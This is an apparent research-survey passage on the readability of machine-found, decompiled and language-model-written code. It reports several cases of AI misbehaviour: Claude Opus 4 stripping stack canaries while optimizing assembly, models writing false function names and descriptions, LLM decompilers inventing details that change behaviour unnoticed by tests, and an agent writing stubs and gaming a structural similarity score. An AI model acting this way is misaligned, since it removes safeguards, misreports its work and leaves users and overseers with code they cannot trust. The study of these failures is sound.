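Searches sometimes find whole loops that people can explain. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) includes a machine-found sorting program with a comment on almost every line. The program compares items some distance apart, then repeatedly cuts that distance to about three quarters of its previous value until it compares neighbours. The commentary links it to comb sort, which dates from 1980. As with the round-robin scheduler, the reader only has to recognize a known algorithm.

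A superoptimizer can also remove a program's method. Cabrera Arteaga, Donde and colleagues (2020), in *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode*, ran Souper on 12 small programs. One tried numbers in turn to find the smallest whose square ends in 269,696. Souper replaced the loop with the answer, 25,264, and the program shrank from 45 instructions to 21. The new program is correct and easy to follow, but nobody could tell from it what the number means. To change the ending 269,696, a programmer would need the original source. This was the extreme case, and the median reduction in size was 0.33%.

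Language models can work on much longer code because they don't depend on a solver. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 assembly programs, many with loops, that averaged 130 lines. They trained a small model with a reward equal to the speedup if a program passed all its tests and zero otherwise. On 200 new programs, 95.0% of its versions passed the tests, and they ran 1.46 times as fast on average as gcc's best code. Among the models they tested without this training, Claude Opus 4 had the largest average speedup, 1.43 times, and 51.5% of its versions passed.

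Some of the changes make the code clearer. Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a number with a single instruction that does the same. But in roughly a quarter of the programs it also removed the stack canary, a value the compiler places in memory so that the program stops if a bug overwrites the data next to it. The new versions are faster, and they pass the same tests because normal inputs never trigger the check.

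Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers couldn't handle the loops and jumps in their programs. The programs averaged about nine tests each, which covered 96.2% of the lines. The prompt asked for assembly code only and forbade comments. A reader who wanted to know why a 130-line version was faster, or whether it had dropped a safety check, would therefore have to compare it with the original line by line.

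## Can machine-invented functions be given names and descriptions that are true?

Superoptimizers shorten one piece of code at a time, while library learning shortens many programs at once by turning the code they share into functions with labels such as "f17". How easily people can read the programs then depends largely on whether someone can replace these labels with accurate names and descriptions.

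### Choosing functions by length

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that alternates between solving tasks and reorganizing its solutions. The system starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, most of them consisting of example inputs and outputs. It first searches for programs that solve the tasks, then looks for code that recurs in the solutions and adds the most useful pieces to its language as functions. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, and repeats the cycle with the larger language.

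DreamCoder chooses functions that minimize description length, the total length of the library and the programs rewritten with it. In one run on 109 tasks involving lists of numbers, it produced about 20 functions in layers. It first found a function that keeps only some items of a list, then used it to find the largest number, used that function to find the nth largest, and used that one to sort. The sorting program makes five function calls and takes the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Written in the original operations, it needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues call that version "long and cryptic".

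DreamCoder's developers judged its learned functions interpretable by inspecting them, without testing whether other readers understood them. Many were easy to recognize because programmers already had names for them. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with a few operations from the 1959 language Lisp and solved 20 introductory programming exercises. It rediscovered standard functions such as "map", which applies an operation to every item in a list, and "fold", which combines a list into one result. That is a real achievement for the search, but textbook exercises favour functions that programmers already know. Tasks outside the usual curriculum could produce functions with no existing names.

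DreamCoder rewrites each program in many equivalent ways to expose shared patterns, which takes a lot of time and memory. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, built a faster tool, Stitch, which looks for patterns in the programs as they stand. They illustrate it with three small programs, which appear here without some notation. The second applies a calculation to each item x of a list xs:

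```
before                             size    after                      size
(+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))                  7     (f (+ 2 4) 2)                5
map (+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))) xs           9     map (f 4 (+ 3 x)) xs         7
(* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1))))            9     (* 2 (f x (+ 2 1)))          7

f(a, b) = (+ 3 (* a b))      5
total                               25                                 24
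```

The sizes count operations, numbers and variables. Stitch's own measure differs in detail but has the same form. If a function uses each of its inputs once, the saving is:

```
saving = uses x (size - inputs - 1) - size
       = 3 x (5 - 2 - 1) - 5
       = 1
```

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in one piece at a time. A more specific pattern can match only where the vaguer one did, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completion could save. It drops a pattern once that limit falls below the best saving so far. Bowers and colleagues report that this makes Stitch 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method, with libraries of similar quality.

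The winning function in the example multiplies two numbers and adds 3. An accurate description is easy to write, but it only repeats the code, because the function has no purpose beyond making these three programs shorter. Compression finds what programs have in common, which may not be an idea people find useful.

### A function for vowels

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, added a language model to this process. In one of their three sets of tasks, the system had to edit words according to instructions such as "if there is vowel replace that with s". Many of the solutions contained this expression, which matches any vowel:

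```
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

The repeated code has nine symbols, so five uses take up 45. Turning it into a function cuts that to 14, with nine for the function itself and one for each use. As with x & (x-1), the name doesn't affect the saving. Stitch called this function "fn_42".

LILO then prompts a language model to document each new function. The model receives the functions that already have names, the code of the unnamed one, and up to ten programs that use it, each with the instruction it carries out. It returns a name and a short description. For fn_42 it returned "vowel_regex", where "regex" is short for regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Later functions can use earlier names, so the code for a consonant became "not vowel_regex". The prompt allowed the model to return no name if it had no good one, but the GPT models Grand and colleagues used never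 did so.

Grand and colleagues added this step because the language model that wrote LILO's programs did worse when given unnamed functions. The table shows the average percentage of new tasks solved over three runs. "Search" means the system also tried programs systematically, as DreamCoder does.

| | Editing words | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.13 | 88.67 | 32.13 |
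| With unnamed functions | 53.20 | 85.76 | 21.02 |
| With names and descriptions | 62.93 | 88.03 | 21.02 |
| With names, descriptions and search | 77.07 | 96.76 | 48.95 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.60 | 96.44 | 37.84 |

On word editing, unnamed functions lowered the average by 22.93 points, and naming them recovered 9.73. The paper's text gives the drop as 30.60, but that compares the best runs (90.00 and 59.40) rather than the averages. Full LILO did better still, but nearly all of that gain on this task came from the search, since the model with search and no library solved 76.60%. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 14 points for full LILO on this task. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

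In a separate test, a systematic search that uses no language model, and so ignores names, solved 22.00% of the word-editing tasks with the original operations and 64.27% with LILO's library. So the functions themselves were useful, and the trouble with unnamed ones was working out when to use them, which is much the same problem a person has when reading "fn_42" in a program.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

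Naming the functions did not change the average result on the drawing tasks, which Grand and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the documentation. The model named one function "turtle_loop_move_rotate" (a turtle, in this language, is the pen that draws), which describes the steps but leaves out that the function draws a polygon. Another function draws a polygon with sides twice the standard length, but the model called it "double_length_loop_move_rotate" and wrongly described the length as doubling with each step. A triangle drawn that way would have sides of 1, 2 and 4 and would not close.

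The paper prints its libraries in full, so anyone can compare the descriptions with the code. The word-editing library, which helped the language model, turns out to have similar mistakes:

| Function and inputs | Result a reader would expect | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| replace_first_occurrence: "ocean", "c", "u" | "ouean" | "uccean" |
| replace_substring_if_match: "e", "c", "cat" | "eat" | "ceat" |
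| append_reverse_cdr: "table", "oj" | "lbatoj" | "tabloj" |

The first function removes the first letter of the word, whatever it is, instead of looking for an occurrence of anything, and puts the two other inputs in front in reverse order. The second keeps the match and adds a letter after it. The description of the third mentions reversing the order of the pieces, but the function's task is only to replace the last letter.

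Six of the ten descriptions also wrongly mention pieces of text "separated by periods". The period in the code stands for any letter, as in the library's program for "if there is any letter add l before that", so the functions split a word into letters. The model documents functions one after another and is given the earlier descriptions each time, which probably helped the mistake spread.

Despite these mistakes, the model solved more word-editing tasks with the descriptions than without them. Its prompt also contained solved examples, so it could copy how a function was used without relying on the description. A higher solve rate is therefore weak evidence that the documentation is true.

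Some errors are harder to notice. The scene library has a function called "filter_objects_by_material", and its description mentions objects of "the specified material". But the user can't specify one, and the function always returns the metal objects. Another, "filter_objects_by_color", takes a colour and should return the objects that have it. Its code goes through the scene one object at a time and replaces everything of the wrong colour with the current object. Suppose the scene contains a red cube and a blue ball:

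```
                     looking for red         looking for green
start                red cube, blue ball     red cube, blue ball
after the red cube   red cube, red cube      red cube, red cube
after the blue ball  red cube, red cube      blue ball, blue ball
```

The answer for red is right apart from the duplicate. For green, the answer should be an empty list, but the printed code returns the blue ball. The description is accurate for every scene with at least one object of the right colour, and the examples given to the model may all have been of that kind. The library also has "filter_by_color", which handles the empty case correctly but has nearly the same name and description, so a programmer choosing between the two would have no reason to prefer it.

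### What names do for human readers

Most of the experiments on people concern variable names. Two studies cited in *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) found that people understand code faster with full, descriptive names, but *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) reports conflicting findings about abbreviations.

Names seem to help most when the code is difficult. For *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021), researchers rewrote six functions so that each intermediate result had a meaningful name. People understood five of the six better, and the gain was larger for functions that had been harder to understand. The researchers call the experiment relatively modest. They also regretted naming the result of one comparison "isGreater". Only the next line used that result, and they thought most programmers would not have named it.

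*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment in which Avidan and Feitelson showed people real functions, either with their original variable names or with the names changed to a, b, c and so on. Some of the original names were so misleading that people did better with the letters, though the programmers presumably hadn't meant to mislead anyone. Like those names, the ones in LILO's library are plausible, were chosen with access to the code, and are sometimes wrong.

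To learn what a function called "f17" does, a reader has to open it or look at how other code uses it, which is slow but usually leads to the right answer. A name like "replace_first_occurrence" gives the reader no reason to look. A good name mainly helps by letting people skip the code inside a function, so a wrong name can go unnoticed for a long time. In Brooks's account of reading, readers keep a guess until some code contradicts it, and here the contradicting code is the part they skipped. *How Developers Choose Names* mentions a study in which experienced developers preferred relying on variable names to relying on comments, so a correct comment next to a wrong name may not be enough to prevent the mistake.

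These errors add up in a large program. Suppose that nine out of ten descriptions are right and that mistakes are independent. Someone who relies on three descriptions has a 73% chance (0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9) that all of them are right. With ten descriptions the chance falls to 35%. In LILO's library the mistakes weren't independent. Someone who learned that the first "separated by periods" was wrong could correct the other five, but someone who didn't know would find each repetition reassuring.

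### How to test a description

Researchers often score automatic naming tools by how often they reproduce the original programmer's choice. *How Developers Choose Names* cites a tool by Raychev that did so for 62% of variables, and notes that functions are harder to name because the name has to express something more abstract. Matching the original is weak evidence that a name is true. Developers in the study's experiment chose widely varying names for the same thing, so a tool can miss the original name and still be right, and Avidan and Feitelson found that the original may mislead. Machine-invented functions can't be scored this way because they never had an original name, unlike functions in compiled programs, whose names the compiler discarded.

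A description, like the specifications of Bursuc and colleagues, states what code does, so it can be tested against the code. Someone could give the description, without the code, to a programmer or another language model, ask for a function that fits it, and run both functions on many inputs. For "replace_first_occurrence", the first test word would probably expose the mistake. For "filter_objects_by_color", the two versions would agree (ignoring duplicates) until a test used a colour that was not in the scene, so the choice of inputs matters. Grand and colleagues leave checks of the documentation to future work, and suggest having the model produce several answers and compare them, or verify its own claims.

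A description such as "Multiplies two numbers and adds 3" would pass every test but may not help the reader much. A good description also covers when to use the function, which can't be checked by comparing outputs.

### When the measure of length includes names

Counting a program's symbols doesn't take into account what its functions are called, but measuring its length with a language model does. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure a program by how improbable its text is according to a language model. A word with a probability of one half adds one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. Ordinary code with familiar names is therefore "shorter" than strange code with the same number of symbols. The researchers adopted this measure because minimizing only the size of programs can make them unreadable, as in Perl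 Golf, a game in which people write the shortest possible Perl program.

The Librarian system groups related Python programs and asks a language model for eight versions of a shared library, with the programs rewritten to use it. It discards versions that pass fewer tests than the originals and keeps the one with the lowest total description length. On ten collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems, this cut the description length by 47% and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads) by 34%. The share of tests passed rose by about six percentage points to 90.67%.

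Kovačič and colleagues compared description length with human judgment on 19 pairs of rewritten programs. Four of the paper's authors, who did not know the scores, picked the better version of each pair. Their choices agreed with description length more than with token count or a standard complexity score, although token count also did reasonably well. They were instructed to focus on whether the functions would be reusable in other programs, and to ignore comments and small naming differences. The study gives some support to description length as a guide to good library design, but it leaves open whether the names were right or whether readers understood the programs.

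A name can be probable but false. "replace_first_occurrence" is a very ordinary function name, so a language model would likely assign it a higher probability than an accurate name such as "replace_first_letter_with_two_strings".

Programs in a collection called each library function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. Such a function saves nothing through reuse, and a reader has to look elsewhere for code that could have been written inline. It can still be worth having if its name marks a meaningful step, as the experiment with intermediate results suggests, but then the name matters even more.

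Library design for larger programs was much less successful. Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini to build shared libraries for groups of small projects and for pairs of larger ones, which averaged about 6,400 lines each. By the same measure, all the results they list were longer than the originals. The larger projects grew to between 120% and 180% of their original length, and one group of small ones grew to 910%. Some agents ignored their own plans. Others wrote and imported a library, then rewrote the same code without using it. Because the agents did so badly, the researchers never tried Librarian's full method on these projects. These agents were strong for early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

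### Functions that come with their own definition

Mathematical formulas are a more favourable case. In *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026) built GrowLibm to find mathematical functions that a scientific program would benefit from having in a fast, accurate library. GrowLibm collects the expressions that a superoptimizer called Herbie considers while rewriting formulas to reduce rounding errors. GrowLibm then ranks these expressions by how often they occur and how badly Herbie does on them, favouring small ones.

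One of GrowLibm's results for PROJ, a library that map makers use to convert coordinates, was the function log((1+x)/(1-x)). At least eight lines of PROJ compute it with different variables, sometimes with the fraction upside down. GrowLibm treats these as the same function because turning the fraction over only changes the sign of the answer.

GrowLibm outputs formulas, and Regehr and colleagues added the names, partly for their own benefit. A wrong name would do less harm here than in LILO's library, because the formula next to it is a complete definition and fits on one line. One function, log(tan(π/4 + x/2)), already had a name, the inverse Gudermannian, which mathematicians associate with the Mercator map projection. That name is more useful than an invented one because readers can use it to find what other people have written about the function.

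Even with exact formulas, the researchers did not always see why a function was worth having. For a program that models fluids, GrowLibm suggested a function that squares x-1 and then raises the result to the power y, and they couldn't see why it included the square. An expert on such functions explained that a square is never negative, whereas negative numbers are hard to raise to a power accurately. Herbie then used the function 87 times in 24 short calculations. The researchers were also surprised that GrowLibm proposed sin(xy), which looks easy to compute accurately. When x and y are very large, the rounding error in their product can exceed a full cycle of the sine, making the result meaningless. Herbie used ten of the twelve functions GrowLibm proposed for three programs. Accurate versions of the other two, the sine and cosine of a quotient, were far too slow.

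A formula can also be a misleading description of the code that computes it. Regehr and colleagues print a short version of log((1+x)/(1-x)) that is accurate only when x is between about -0.17 and 0.17. In the map calculation it was written for, x never exceeds 0.082, so this is a sensible way to save time. But at x = 0.9, the formula gives 2.944 and the printed code gives about 2.871. Anyone who relied on the formula or the function's name, "log1pmd", would get an answer 2.5% too low. The limit is given in the accompanying text but not in the name or the code.

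## What does reverse engineering of compiled programs show about reading code without names?

Reverse engineers work out what a compiled program does without its source code, usually to analyse malware, find security flaws or keep old software running. Like people reading the output of library learning, they work with functions that have no names, though theirs had names originally. Researchers have observed and tested reverse engineers, so there is some evidence on how well people can understand code without names.

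### What a compiler discards

A compiler keeps what the processor needs. Comments disappear, and variables become positions in memory or registers. Types, which state whether a value is a whole number, a letter or a record with several fields, leave traces only in the choice of instructions. Function names can survive, but developers often remove them before release, which produces a stripped binary. An optimizing compiler also changes the program's structure. It may, for example, copy a short function into every place that uses it or repeat the body of a loop to reduce jumps. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as many-to-one, meaning that different source programs can produce the same machine code, so nobody can recover the original with certainty.

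A decompiler turns a compiled program back into code resembling its source. Two widely used ones are Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency, and Hex-Rays, which works with a commercial tool called IDA Pro. They separate the bytes into instructions, trace where each value comes from and goes, and match patterns of jumps to loops and conditions. Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware*, show a function in assembly that contains these seven instructions, here with notes:

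```
pushl  -0x4(%ebp)         pass i to foo
call   foo
add    $0x4,%esp          clear up after the call
mov    %eax,%edx          edx = foo(i)
mov    -0x8(%ebp),%eax    eax = product
imul   %edx,%eax          eax = eax * edx
mov    %eax,-0x8(%ebp)    product = eax
```

A decompiler can reduce machine instructions to a single line such as "v2 = v2 * foo(v1)". The instructions specify the multiplication exactly, but the names "i" for v1 and "product" for v2 are only inferences from how the code uses the two values.

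*REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) gives an example in which the decompiler also loses a type. In the source, "data" is a record containing a whole number a, a short whole number b and an unsigned (never negative) whole number c.

```
source                             decompiled from the stripped binary

int sum() {                        int FUNC(void) {
  data val;                          int local_1c;
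                                     short local_18[2];
                                     int local_14;
  scanf("%d %d %d",                  scanf("%d %d %d",
    &val.a, &val.b, &val.c);           &local_1c, local_18, &local_14);
  return val.a + val.b + val.c;      return local_14 + local_18[0]
}                                           + local_1c;
                                   }
```

The digits after "local_" give a position in memory in base 16, so 1c, 18 and 14 stand for 28, 24 and 20. The record has become three unrelated variables, and c is no longer unsigned. The field b needs only two bytes, but the compiler left two unused bytes after it so that c would start at a multiple of four. The decompiler treated this gap as part of b, so b looks like a list of two numbers. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) describes the same kind of mistake.

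This function is still easy to follow, but lists make things worse. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FidelityGPT*, print a short search function whose source refers to the last item of a list as arr[len-1]. The decompiled version has:

```
*(_DWORD *)(4LL * a2 - 4 + a1)
```

a1 is the address where the list starts and a2 is the list's length. Each item takes four bytes, so the last one begins 4 x (a2 - 1) bytes after the start, or 4 x a2 - 4. The expression is correct, but it occurs five times in the function, with its terms in two different orders, and the reader has to recognise it each time.

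### How experts read

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked 16 reverse engineers to choose a program they had recently analysed and repeat the analysis while sharing their screens. The sessions averaged 70 minutes, but the original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

The engineers began with an overview of what the program does. They used it to pick out functions that seemed likely to matter, then scanned those for beacons. For example, a request for secure random numbers near several operations that shift bits suggests cryptography. The scan produced guesses and questions, which the engineers settled by running the program or reading a stretch of code closely. They then scanned again with what they had learned, repeating the cycle until they reached their goal. This process is close to Brooks's account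 of how people understand programs.

The engineers therefore read in detail only the parts they thought most likely to be useful. We can't tell from a qualitative study of 16 people what share of a program that usually is, but the time detailed reading takes explains why they don't read everything. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about decompiled snippets of fewer than 150 lines. That is at most about 230 lines an hour, near the bottom of the range for careful inspection of ordinary source code.

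Reverse engineers also use their goal to decide what to skip. Someone looking for a flaw in the way a program opens files can ignore the code that draws its menus. Changing the program safely is harder, because a change may affect code they skipped.

### Experiments with readers

Yakdan and colleagues tested whether the form of decompiled code matters when the underlying program is the same. Their decompiler DREAM produces code without "goto", an instruction that jumps to another place in the program. An extended version, DREAM++, also simplifies expressions and conditions and names variables based on how the code uses them. *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation* reports that students and professionals both did significantly better with DREAM++ on six tasks taken from real malware. Class Central's *Helping Johnny to Analyze Malware*, a course listing and therefore a weak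 source for figures, reports that participants solved three times as many tasks with DREAM++ as with Hex-Rays and twice as many as with DREAM.

The changes preserved what the program does, so presentation alone seems to have made a large difference. The comparison can't show how much of that difference came from the names, because DREAM++ changed the names, expressions and conditions together.

Readers disagree about what good presentation is. In a study for *dewolf* (2022), a project to improve a decompiler, each participant saw one of three versions of a function that generates internet addresses and had to say which addresses it could produce. The answer depended on noticing, for example, that the code never uses the letter z. Participants also judged the quality of the code, and they had no general preference on the number of variables, their types or how the decompiler had rebuilt the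 structure.

Language models have made this kind of presentation much easier to produce. In a user study for *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people compared versions of decompiled functions, and the model-based version received the most votes. The researchers report that beginners gained the most from it, while people with more than four years of experience rated it lower. They suggest that experts need less help because they can already read raw decompiler output. But the votes and ratings were opinions about the code, and beginners are also less likely to notice when a pleasant version is wrong.

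A larger study, *Decompiling the Synergy* by Basque and colleagues (2026), examined people working with a language model. According to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), it combined an online survey of 153 people with two security challenges and used GPT-4o as its default model. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, report that 48 people took part in the challenges and that working with a model improved performance. Basque and colleagues measured understanding as a score divided by the time taken, and this rate separated self-described experts from novices. But the rate mixes understanding with speed, so someone who grasps five points in an hour has a higher rate than someone who grasps all seven in two hours, although the slower person understands the program better.

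Doria and colleagues then gave the same two programs, a server with its own protocol and a program that stores encrypted files, to nine language models working on their own. Each model could inspect the code with IDA Pro but could not run it, and had to write up its findings. Another model, GPT-5.1, marked each write-up on seven yes-or-no points, and the researchers checked its marking against 96 human write-ups that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the best human analysts on both programs. The other six were less consistent.

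Human analysts kept returning to functions they had already seen and followed the connections between them, while the strongest models jumped around the program, collected a lot of code and rarely went back. Doria and colleagues call this "greedy fetching". The models can do this because the code stays in their input, whereas a person forgets it. When the researchers supplied the original source code instead of decompiled code, several weaker models improved, but the researchers detected no significant change for the strongest ones. This may only mean that the strongest models had little to gain on such small programs, and with five runs per condition the test could miss a modest effect.

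Program size also limits the method. Among 4,000 real programs, the share whose decompiled code was too long for a million-token input ranged from 1.9% to 39.1% across groups of programs. Assembly took up about twice as much space.

### Recovering names and types

A decompiler can get a few names from the standard functions that a program calls. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), the decompiler names one variable "n", which hints at a length, and another just "v29". In the source, "n" is "ip_hdrlen", the length of an internet packet's header.

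Learned tools do better because, as *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* explains, people write repetitive code in similar situations, so a model that has seen enough of it can predict a likely name. *DIRE* (2019) reports names identical to the originals in up to 74.3% of cases.

Newer results are much lower. Won and colleagues removed very short functions from their benchmark, along with duplicates, so that models couldn't see the same function in training and testing. They tested seven fairly small open models of similar size, from 2023 to 2025. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of suggested names that are right with the share of original names the model recovers. From decompiled code, the best results on any type of processor were 0.38 for function names, 0.24 for variable names and 0.06 for types, where only an exact match counted. The benchmark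 doesn't cover the largest models, which may do considerably better.

Compiler optimization made variable names much harder to recover. On programs for ordinary 64-bit PC processors, Qwen2.5 scored 0.21 on unoptimized code and 0.05 at the lowest level of optimization. Won and colleagues attribute this to steps such as merging functions and replacing variables with constants, which remove the cues a model relies on. Scores for function names hardly changed. Kohli and colleagues used 45,000 samples to test tools that rebuild whole functions, and also found that performance drops under aggressive optimization. Stripping the names mainly made the results less readable.

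A misleading name can still score well. Developers rarely pick identical names (Won and colleagues cite a 6.9% chance that two developers choose the same name for a function), so the benchmark gives credit for synonyms. In its worked example, the original name is "extract_trim_name" and the model suggests "get_file_name". The word "name" matches, "get" counts as a synonym of "extract", and "trim" is missing, for a score of 0.8. The benchmark doesn't penalize the wrong word "file". Doing so would lower the score to 0.67, but the reader would still expect a function that fetches the name of a file.

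Some names carry knowledge from outside the program. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a function that is called "sub_1CDC0" in decompiled code and "tableRemoveWhite" in the source. With patience, a reader of the decompiled version could find that it goes through a table, tests one byte for each entry and removes some entries. The word "white" comes from garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory, where it traditionally marks objects that nothing seems to be using any more. A reader who doesn't know that convention could describe every step and still not know why the entries are removed.

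SK2Decompile splits decompilation between two models. One rebuilds the structure with placeholder names, and its training rewards code that compiles. The other chooses the names, and its training rewards names close in meaning to the originals.

### Cleaner code that does something else

FidelityGPT, which uses a language model to correct decompiled code, turned the long expression in the search function back into array[size - 1] and chose sensible names. But it declared the result as an unsigned number. The original function returns -1 when it finds nothing, and an unsigned number can't be negative, so a check for a result below zero would never detect a failed search. Zhou and colleagues report a fix rate of 94% for the distortions their system detected, but only 64% on a stricter measure, the corrected fix rate.

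Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how often such changes alter what code does. They compared the decompiled version of each function with the original on many generated inputs. The table covers 291 functions from real software libraries.

| Decompiler | Compiles | Compiles and matches the original on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
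| Ghidra, then LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% |
| Ghidra, then DeGPT with a Qwen model | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| Hex-Rays, then GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% |
| Hex-Rays, then SK2Decompile | 41% | 32% |

Most of Ghidra's failures are obvious because the code doesn't compile. With LLM4Decompile, a model trained for decompilation, 28% of the functions compile but behave differently from the original. 42 functions matched the original only after the model's changes, while 77 matched only without them.

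One function in the study, decode6, converts a position in a sequence into coordinates on a grid. The sequence fills the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, except for the last band. On a grid 16 wide and 8 high, two full bands are followed by one only four columns wide. Position 100 falls in the last band, which starts at position 2 x 8 x 6 = 96. It is four cells in, so it is at the start of the band's second row, and the right answer is (12, 6).

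SK2Decompile's version stores the band width in one variable, which it changes from 6 to 4 for the last band. It then uses the same variable to calculate where that band starts, which gives 2 x 8 x 4 = 64 and a final answer of (8, -2), which is off the grid. The code is short and tidy, and it passed all ten tests supplied with the function because none of them reached the last band. It was wrong on 30 of 100 generated inputs, while the raw output of both Ghidra and Hex-Rays was right on all of them.

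Across three established sets of test programs, 4.9% of the decompiled versions that passed every supplied test differed from the original on some other input. Most of these versions gave a different output without crashing. In 25 of 287 functions with known security flaws, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on the input that exposes the flaw. An analyst who read only that version might conclude that the program was safe.

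Liu and colleagues trace many of these errors to language models filling visible gaps with invented details. A raw decompiler writes "undefined4" for a four-byte value whose type it can't determine, so the reader can see that the type is unknown. A language model usually supplies a type, a field name or a function call. Among the versions that compiled, 53% of those containing an invented name for one of these, found in neither the decompiled input nor the original source, behaved differently, compared with 20% of the rest. Harder functions may cause both the inventions and the errors, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. DeGPT, which edits the decompiled code in place and leaves most placeholders alone, changed behaviour much less often. LILO's false function names pose the same danger, but here the code changes along with the names.

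### Agents with a score to raise

Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, first gave a coding agent control of Ghidra and asked it to make decompiled programs more readable. The agent analyzed the first few functions thoroughly, then started writing stubs, which are functions with little or no code. In programs with hundreds of functions, only 10% to 15% received real analysis. The agent also lost track of its decisions about one function before it reached others that used that function, so names and types were inconsistent across the program.

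They then gave the agent a score for how closely its code, once compiled, resembled the structure of the original program. The score rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read. Keeping names like "var_48" and the decompiler's odd loops was the safest way to stay close to the original. In one example, "rax", the name of a processor register, replaced both "result" and "i" in a simple loop.

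Their solution was a combined score:

```
score = gate x (0.34 x familiarity + 0.33 x simplicity + 0.33 x idiom)
gate  = 1 if structural similarity is at least 0.85, otherwise 0.1
```

Familiarity measures how probable the code is according to a small language model. Simplicity falls with the number of paths, the depth of nesting and the length of a function, and idiom falls with features such as placeholder names and jumps. Archibald and Thijssen tested the score on 210 small programs that do textbook tasks such as sorting. When the agent couldn't run commands, 53 of the programs fell short of the target score, compared with 18 when it could compile its code and read the error messages.

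They acknowledge that the same score guided the agent and judged the result, and that nobody has checked the score with human readers. The score also seems open to the errors that Liu and colleagues found. A common but false name improves it in two ways, by raising familiarity and by removing a placeholder. The gate compares the shape of the code but not its results. The faulty version of decode6 has a single condition, like the original, so it might well pass.

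### How far the comparison with synthesized code holds

Reverse engineers can assume that somebody designed the program. The beacons they look for come from programmers' habits, and tools can predict names because programmers repeat themselves. Code from a superoptimizer or an evolutionary search isn't shaped by those habits. A decompiler run on Massalin's four-instruction sign program would have no source expression to restore, because nobody wrote one. The drop in scores for variable names suggests that even modest optimization removes many of the cues in code that people designed, and code found by search may never have had them.

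Readers of synthesized code have other advantages over reverse engineers. Votipka and colleagues note that reverse engineers usually have no source, internal documentation or access to the developers, and that some programs are deliberately made hard to analyze. Someone who runs a search has the specification or the scoring program, the tests and often a record of earlier attempts. The mathematicians who studied AlphaEvolve's hypercube program knew from the start what it was for, which reverse engineers spend much of their effort finding out.

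This advantage applies mainly to the program as a whole. A specification usually doesn't describe the functions inside, so a reader who opens "f17" is in much the same position as a reverse engineer who opens "sub_1CDC0". The reverse engineer at least knows that a programmer probably had a purpose for the function.

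## Is code written by language models readable and maintainable?

Language models give functions ordinary names and add comments, so readers rarely meet an unexplained name like "f17", but the code can still be hard to change. Researchers have studied how maintainable it is by computing scores from its text, following real projects over months, and asking people to extend code that someone else wrote with a model's help. The results are mixed, partly because these methods measure different things.

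### Scores computed from the text

In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), the language models GPT-5, Claude-4.6, DeepSeek-v4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 wrote Python functions for 2,735 tasks that people had already solved. A thousand tasks came from open-source projects and the rest from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The human solutions all date from before 2022, when few people programmed with chatbots.

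Ye and colleagues scored each function on 21 textual features, such as its layout, its wording and the disorder in its symbols. They had fitted the score to 360 snippets that people had labelled readable or unreadable, and it correctly labelled 74% of the snippets held back from the fitting. Like earlier readability scores, it predicts people's opinions of code, which are a weak guide to how well they understand it.

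On tasks from real projects, the models' functions scored higher than the human ones 57% of the time. On LeetCode the figure was 51%, and GPT-5 won only 42% of its comparisons there. The human LeetCode solutions were the most upvoted ones, so they set a high standard. Overall the difference was small, and a score that mislabels one snippet in four could miss faults that matter to a reader.

The human and model functions had different faults. Two of the researchers examined 1,000 pairs of functions and labelled what was wrong with the less readable one in each pair. In human code they mostly noted missing comments (60 cases) and inconsistent style (58), compared with 10 and 15 cases in the models' code. The models' main fault was unnecessary complexity (48 cases). Their functions also had 24 cases of comments that only repeat the code, compared with 3 in the human functions. The models also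 called unfamiliar libraries without explanation and used several variables for the same job. Each human function was compared with the best-scoring of the models' attempts, so these faults remained in the models' better work.

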